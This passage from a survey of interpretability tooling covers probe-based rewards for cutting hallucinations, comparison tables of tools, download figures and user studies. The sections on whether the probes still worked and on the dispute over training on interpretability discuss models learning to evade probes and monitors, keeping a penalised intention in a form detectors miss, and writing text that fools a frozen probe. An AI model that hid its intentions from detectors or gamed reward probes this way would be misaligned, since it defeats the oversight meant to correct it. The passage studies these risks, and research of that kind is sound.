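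The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before, so it did not reach its 10% by saying less. Most benchmark scores hardly changed, though the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search as the reward for the first 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000, while the probes cost about $3,800. When the original Gemma wrote 256 corrections for each error, choosing among them with the probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than choosing by Gemma's own ratings.

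### Whether the probes still worked

Rewarding a model based on a probe could teach it to score well on the probe without becoming more accurate. Prasad and colleagues tested for this by running the reward probes on the trained model's activations instead of the frozen copy's. They used the probes to choose the best of 32 corrections and had Gemini check the results. The success rates were essentially the same with either model's activations, so the probes could still distinguish good corrections from bad ones. This comparison used a single training run.

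The probes for false claims also remained useful, although training had not rewarded the model for satisfying them. On the trained model, about 85% of the claims they flagged were false, and they flagged 56% of all false claims.

Gemini supplied both the labels for the probes and the final verdicts. If Gemini wrongly accepts some kinds of false claim, the probes will have learned to accept them too, and the evaluation will not reveal the error. The researchers checked samples by hand to reduce this risk. They acknowledge that the model might learn to evade the probes if training continued past their 360 steps.

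### The dispute over training on interpretability

In February 2026, Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* presented this kind of work as a general programme. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, the company announced the programme along with a $150 million investment round, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome.

The objection is that any method of reading a model's internals gets worse once developers train against it. Participants in *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, an online discussion of the essay, call such training "the most forbidden technique". In the standard case, a detector finds signs of a bad intention in the activations and developers penalise them. The model then keeps the intention in a different form, so the fault remains but the detector can no longer detect it. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge earlier research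 in which models learned to evade monitors.

Goodfire agrees that the naive version, sending gradients back through a probe to reduce unwanted behaviour, fails because the model learns to evade the probe. It proposes looking at what each training example would teach and letting the model learn only part of it. For example, a text that does arithmetic in the voice of a pirate teaches both arithmetic and pirate talk, and the developer might want only the arithmetic. Deleting the pirate directions from the gradient does not work either, because the model learns the same behaviour another way. Goodfire says that other algorithms avoid this by not working against the training objective.

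One participant in the discussion thinks that choosing among the lessons in the data may be structurally different from punishing a detected thought. Another replies that the difference would matter only if developers could identify and correctly interpret *every* component of what the model learns, because otherwise the training pressure moves into the components they missed. A third notes that human compassion seems to involve a reward that responds to beliefs about other people and generally lasts into old age, so a link between internal states and rewards need not destroy itself.

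The steering experiment supports the critics. Training against a push along the refusal direction made that direction less effective, which nobody had intended. XMD's explanation loss failed in a related way, since a classifier could match the marked words in its last layer without changing what it relied on. The formatting results also fit the warning about components that nobody understands, because the developers' concept of "bold text" did not match what their probe measured.

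Other results favour Goodfire. After filtering and reward shaping, the refusal direction worked about as well as before, and the reward probes in the hallucination study could still rank corrections. Optimisation therefore did not ruin the method in these cases, at least for the amount of training involved, contrary to critics who say it *always* does.

But the experiments do not show that Goodfire's explanation is right. In the refusal experiments, the scores came from a frozen model reading fixed text, and the researchers saved them before training began, so the trained model could not change them by rearranging its own activations. In the hallucination study, the model could change the text but not the frozen copy that read it, so it had to write something that the original Gemma would score as a good correction. In both designs, the trained model cannot alter the frozen model used to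 measure it. Feature rewards resemble the standard case quite closely, because the model earns them for a favourable reading from a probe. Neither study tested the selective learning in the pirate example, which is the method the participants were arguing about.

With a frozen copy, the model can still learn to write text that misleads the probe, as it might learn to mislead a human rater. For factual claims, Gemini with web search could check whether this had happened. No comparable check exists for hidden intentions, which worry the critics most.

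Goodfire's sensible answer is to train with one set of interpretability techniques and test with another. Ferreira and colleagues used the same principle when they examined their classifiers with attribution methods they had not used in training. This works only if the two sets do not fail in the same cases. A probe and a steering vector calculated from the same activations may both miss a behaviour that has come to depend on other activations, so developers would also need to test what the model does.

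## What the tools support, who uses them and where they differ

The researchers who tested Goodfire's repairs had the model's weights, its training data and enough hardware to repeat the training. Most people who look at an explanation have much less, which limits what they can correct.

The table compares the main tools and experiments. B and M stand for billions and millions of parameters. "Reach" refers to the three kinds of correction: to the explanation, at inference and to the weights. "After retraining" means the user has to train the model with other software. The last row is ELIA, a web application built for people new to model internals (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026, *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*).

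| Tool or experiment | Attribution | Probing | Visualisation | What a person can correct | Reach | Largest model shown | Who gave the feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME newsgroup experiment | Words | No | Word scores | Words | Weights | Word-based classifier | Online workers |
| LIT | Words | Concept directions | Linked views | Prompts, examples, thresholds | Inference; weights after retraining | 7B | Nobody |
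| Captum | Words, training examples | Concept methods | Static charts | Nothing | None | Any PyTorch model | Nobody |
| Inseq | Words | No | Heat map | Nothing | None | Depends on hardware | Nobody |
| Interpreto | Words, concepts | Planned | Clickable text | Nothing | None | 8B | Nobody |
| CafGa | Phrases | No | Highlighting, curves | Grouping of words | Explanation | GPT-4o mini | Ten people |
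| TransformerLens | User writes it | User writes it | No | Activations | Inference | Depends on hardware | Nobody |
| nnsight | User writes it | User writes it | No | Activations | Inference | 405B | Nobody |
| pyvene | User writes it | User writes it | No | Activations | Inference, as a saved file | Any PyTorch model | Nobody |
| Neuronpedia | Between features | No | Feature pages, graphs | Labels, feature strengths | Explanation; inference | 70B | Visitors, effect not measured |
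| XMD | Words | No | Highlighting | Words | Weights | BigBird | Simulated |
| Later tests of rationale losses | Words | No | No | Words | Weights | Small models such as BERT | Simulated, from existing rationales |
| CAT | Words | No | No | Links between words and answers | Weights | 8B | A few human examples, extended by a model |
| FIND | Features | No | Word clouds | Features | Weights | Network with 30 features | Online workers |
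| SHIFT | Features | Yes | Example texts | Features | Probe's weights; inference | 70M | The researchers |
| Concept ablation fine-tuning | No | No | Example texts | Directions | Weights | 32B | The researchers or a language model |
| Steerling-8B and Clarity | Concepts | Built in | Concept panel | Concept strengths | Inference | 8B | The developers |
| OLMoTrace | No, matching text only | No | Highlighted matches | Nothing | None | 32B | Nobody |
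| LLM Attributor | Training examples | No | Side-by-side lists | Training data, outside the tool | Weights after retraining | 13B | Invented users |
| Bergson and dattri-LLM | Training examples | No | No | Training data, outside the tool | Weights after retraining | 110B | Nobody |
| HILDIF | Training examples | No | No | Similarity ratings | Weights | BERT | One expert |
| Goodfire's ranking of preference pairs | Training pairs | Direction only | No | Groups of pairs | Weights | 7B | The researchers |
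| Predictive data debugging | Features in the pairs | No | Cluster maps | Training data, outside the explorer | Weights after retraining | 8B | The researchers |
| Repairs to preference training | No | Yes | No | Data or reward | Weights | 70B | The researchers |
| Feature rewards | No | Yes | No | Reward | Weights; inference | 12B | Gemini |
| ELIA | Words | No | Heat map, plots, graphs | Nothing | None | 7B | Nobody |

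Ordinary users' judgements changed a model's weights only in the newsgroup experiment and FIND, and both used classifiers far smaller than any current language model. XMD has an interface for this, but its accuracy tests used existing rationales instead of users' clicks. In the work that changed the weights of models with 7 billion parameters or more, researchers or other models made all or most of the decisions.

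Each human decision also covers more as the models grow. A worker in the newsgroup experiment rejected individual words, and in the SHIFT tests researchers read 67 features. Goodfire's researchers removed or reversed 30,000 preference pairs at once. A mistake in the ranking then does more damage, and it is harder to notice because nobody can check that many pairs one by one.

The tools with the richest displays, such as LIT, Neuronpedia and OLMoTrace, do not retrain models, while most experiments that changed large models had no interface for other people to use. XMD is the main exception. The largest model in the table is Llama 3.1 405B, which nnsight can access on remote servers according to skills.sh's *nnsight-remote-interpretability* (2026), but nobody in these studies corrected a model of that size.

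### Downloads and releases

SHAP, the package for game-theoretic attribution scores, is far ahead of the others in downloads. The table converts all counts to weekly figures.

| Package | Downloads per week | Date of count |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 2.9 million | Undated |
| Captum | 60,000 or 108,000 | Undated |
| TransformerLens | 19,000 | April 2026 |
| nnsight | 6,800 | March 2026 |
| Transformers Interpret | 1,000 | Undated |

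The SHAP figure comes from a leaderboard page, *shap*, which lists 12.3 million downloads in 30 days. ClickHouse's *shap* page showed an earlier count of 7.5 million in a month, from when the 2025 version 0.47.2 was the latest. The two Captum figures come from Cloudsmith's *captum* and DepScope's *captum*, and the next two rows come from DepScope's *transformer-lens* and *nnsight*.

These download counts are rough. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* explains that Python's official package index does not display them, partly because its maintainers consider them highly inaccurate. A computer that keeps a local copy of a package can reinstall it without adding to the count, while an automated test may download a new copy every time it runs. The two Captum figures differ by a factor of almost two, so a gap of that size between two packages means little. Such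 errors are unlikely to explain why SHAP has about 150 times as many downloads as TransformerLens. But SHAP works with any machine learning model, and many of its users probably apply it only to tables of numbers.

Some downloads of nnsight and Captum come from people who never call these libraries directly, because Interpreto depends on nnsight, and Inseq and XMD depend on Captum. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) is also built on nnsight and gives more than 50 model variants the uniform names that TransformerLens users are used to.

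A tool's use can decline even when its total downloads are high. Transformers Interpret, an older attribution package, has been downloaded more than a million times, but only 4,498 times in the latest 30 days, according to pepy.tech's *transformers-interpret*. TransformerLens had reached version 3.1 by the end of April 2026, while LIT has not had a release since December 2024. Captum has had 125 code contributors and has 5,416 stars on GitHub, where users mark projects they like (Ecosyste.ms' *github.com/pytorch/captum*), while SHAP has 25,076 stars.

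In a comparison of attribution libraries, Poché and colleagues list faithfulness tests for checking results in Captum and their own Interpreto, but none in Inseq or in SHAP, the most popular package.

### Interviews with fifteen users

Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, asked people who use explanation methods for text models what they use and whether it helps. They contacted 94 experts, 14 of whom were interested, and found one more participant through a referral. They interviewed all 15 by video between December 2023 and September 2024. The participants worked in nine countries and had 2 to 10 years of experience. The paper lists ten participants from industry and five from universities, but its limitations section gives nine and six.

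Eight participants named SHAP, seven named LIME and six named a gradient method. A few also used attention scores, interpretable word embeddings or decision trees. None of these methods accepts feedback from the person reading the explanation.

Eleven of the 15 participants said their methods were not sufficient for their goals. Some complained that computing explanations needs too much memory or takes too long for a live product. Others said that the usual methods become impractical for models as large as ChatGPT, that nobody maintains some of the libraries, or that they could not tell which of several explanations was better. One wanted explanations that help with debugging by "pointing out data samples that influence wrong decisions", which is the aim of training-data attribution.

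Most of the 15 participants in Dhaini and colleagues' study wanted explanations to justify a model's decisions to somebody else. The researchers put 13 wholly or partly in this category, and only one in the category for improving the model. Debugging came up more often than these categories suggest, including among participants classed under justification. Seven participants said explainability was a main requirement in their projects, typically in fields such as finance and medicine, and three said it had not been considered in theirs.

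These proportions come from only 15 volunteers, so they do not represent the profession as a whole. The interviews also ended in September 2024, before several of the tools in the table existed.

### Eight practitioners diagnosing a model

In *Diagnosing Failure Patterns in Large Language Models*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Beekman (2026) observed people as they worked rather than asking them to recall their work. Beekman built a toolkit with 17 performance measures and 13 methods, including benchmark tests, SHAP and integrated gradients. Users can run a model, compare two runs side by side, attach notes and tags, and export a report.

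Eight engineers, data scientists and researchers tried the toolkit between October 2025 and February 2026. Four examined a model that summarises scientific papers, and the other four examined how Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small chatbot, rewrites such papers in simpler language. Each person used the toolkit for about 30 minutes while thinking aloud, then completed questionnaires and an interview. The only training beforehand was an optional video. Beekman then sorted 422 excerpts from the sessions into themes.

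Seven of the eight participants first ran the model with its settings largely unchanged to see what normal output looked like. Before judging the model, all eight checked several kinds of evidence, such as individual outputs and overall scores. One participant used SHAP to confirm a suspicion they had formed from reading the outputs.

Six of the eight participants needed outside help with an unfamiliar method or measure. Even after looking up its definition, they often didn't know what to do about the result. One said they would paste the measures into a chatbot and ask for an interpretation. All eight stayed at an early stage of diagnosis, and their requests show what they wanted to do next. One wanted to clean the data and run the model on the cleaned version. Another wanted to change the prompt and rerun only the worst example, but the toolkit could only rerun the whole set.

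Participants liked the tags. One planned to tag a run as "ignoring input" and use the tags to track failures over time. Such a tag is a human judgement about a fault, but Beekman describes no way to send it to a training program. The participants expected to tag individual examples, but the toolkit only let them tag whole runs. A tag on a whole run would be hard to train on because it doesn't show which answer was bad.

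The study had no comparison group and the models contained no planted fault, so it can't show whether the toolkit helped anyone find more problems. The half-hour sessions were also too short for a difficult diagnosis. Beekman recruited participants through the supervisors' contacts, and acknowledges that having the same person design the toolkit and analyse the sessions risks bias.

In *Developing a user-centered explainability tool to support the NLP Data Scientist*, Nelen (2024) had reached a similar result at the publisher Elsevier. Nelen's tool showed a model's uncertainty, word attributions and contrastive explanations. It fitted into data scientists' work and helped them understand the model, but didn't give them what they needed to make the model more accurate. The two theses shared two supervisors, so they are not fully independent evidence.

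### ELIA and explanations in plain language

ELIA tries to make its charts easier to interpret by having a second model explain them. It analyses OLMo 2 7B in three ways, each on its own page. One page shows attribution scores as a heat map. Another compares the activations for the user's prompt with average activations for 120 kinds of task, such as naming a capital city. The last shows a graph of features, similar to Neuronpedia's. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a larger model that can read images, receives each chart with a summary of the numbers and writes the explanation.

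The explanation can be wrong about the chart, so the software splits it into separate claims and checks them against the data. In the published tests, 628 of 667 claims (94%) passed. Heat maps had the most failures, with 23 of 204 claims (11%). If software cannot check a claim by simple comparison, the model that wrote the explanation judges it, although fixed rules limit its answers. The check covers only whether the text matches the chart, so an accurate description of a heat map will still mislead the reader if the attribution method itself is unfaithful.

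Eighteen computer science undergraduates spent about an hour with ELIA and answered three multiple-choice questions per page. Novices averaged 95%, those with intermediate experience 98% and the most experienced 100%. Eidt and Feldhus found no significant correlation between experience and score, and concluded that the explanations helped close the gap between novices and experienced users.

The study doesn't establish this. Nearly everyone got nearly everything right, so the questions may have been easy. The correlation was 0.30, below the 0.47 or so needed for significance with 18 people. The study also had no group that saw the charts without the written explanations. The students' ratings are more informative. They found the heat map, which is the main display in many tools, hardest to use, with a median of 3 out of 5, and preferred displays they could explore.

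ELIA has no place for students to record faults they see. Eidt and Feldhus mention input editing and other interventions as possible additions.

### The ordinary route: comparing responses

Developers usually collect human corrections for a chatbot without any explanation of the model. In Label Studio, an open-source annotation tool, the standard preference screen shows a prompt and two responses, and the annotator selects the better one. Developers can add a comment box or display a model's suggested label with a confidence score. The screen has no attribution scores, probes or features. A developer could insert highlighted text, but would have to produce the highlighting with other software.

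The choices then go to a training library such as Hugging Face's TRL. For DPO, each training record contains a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. TRL logs figures during training, such as the average gap between the rewards for the two responses, but only the developer sees them.

This route has two advantages over most entries in the comparison table. The restaurant manager needs no technical knowledge to say that one reply is better, and the correction can change the weights of any model the developer can train, whatever its size. But if the manager rejects a reply and writes "too flattering" in the comment box, DPO uses the rejection but not the comment. The preferred reply may also be shorter, more formal or less apologetic, and training can reinforce any of these differences, including unwanted ones, even when every choice is reasonable.

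Editing a reply can give more specific feedback than choosing between replies. If the manager deletes only the flattery, the developer can use the edited reply as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one, so the pair differs in little besides the flattery. Editing takes longer than clicking on the better reply, and the model may still learn something broader, such as writing shorter replies.

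People often have no part in choosing the preferred responses in large preference datasets. In Dolci, for example, rules and AI judges chose most of them, so there was often no annotator to show an explanation to.

### Why the two kinds of software stayed separate

There is fairly direct evidence that people use the tools for different purposes. Most of the interviewees wanted to justify a model to clients, regulators or colleagues, and several of Beekman's participants valued the toolkit's reports for much the same reason. Explanation methods also suit people who can't or don't want to change the model. Sun notes that developers usually apply highlighting after training, so they can use it on many models without modifying or retraining them. The people who rate responses probably rarely run explanation software, but this is an inference, though one consistent with the standard annotation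 screen.

Orgad and colleagues also document that researchers have limited access to closed models and academic incentives to stop once they have explained a model. A customer of a closed chatbot can rate its answers, but only the provider can compute features from its activations or train the model on the ratings.

The cost of retraining is a plausible reason why developers haven't connected the two kinds of software, but the evidence is indirect. The interviewees complained about the cost of producing explanations, not of retraining. Rosser and Lee found that retraining cost more than all their attribution methods together, which would discourage a developer from retraining after every comment. None of these studies asked developers whether cost had kept them from connecting the two.

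The experiments with marked words and formatting probes also show how hard it is to turn a comment into a loss. This difficulty may have kept the software separate, but that is again an inference, since developers might have avoided linking it for other reasons.

XMD helps distinguish between these explanations. Its classifiers were small, open and cheap to train, and its users supplied their own data, so closed weights and high costs were not serious obstacles. Yet none of the 15 people interviewed one to two years after its 2022 release named a tool of this kind. The group was small, and some may not have heard of XMD. But even developers who knew about it had little reason to mark words instead of collecting more labelled examples, because its large gain on film reviews mostly disappeared in later experiments.
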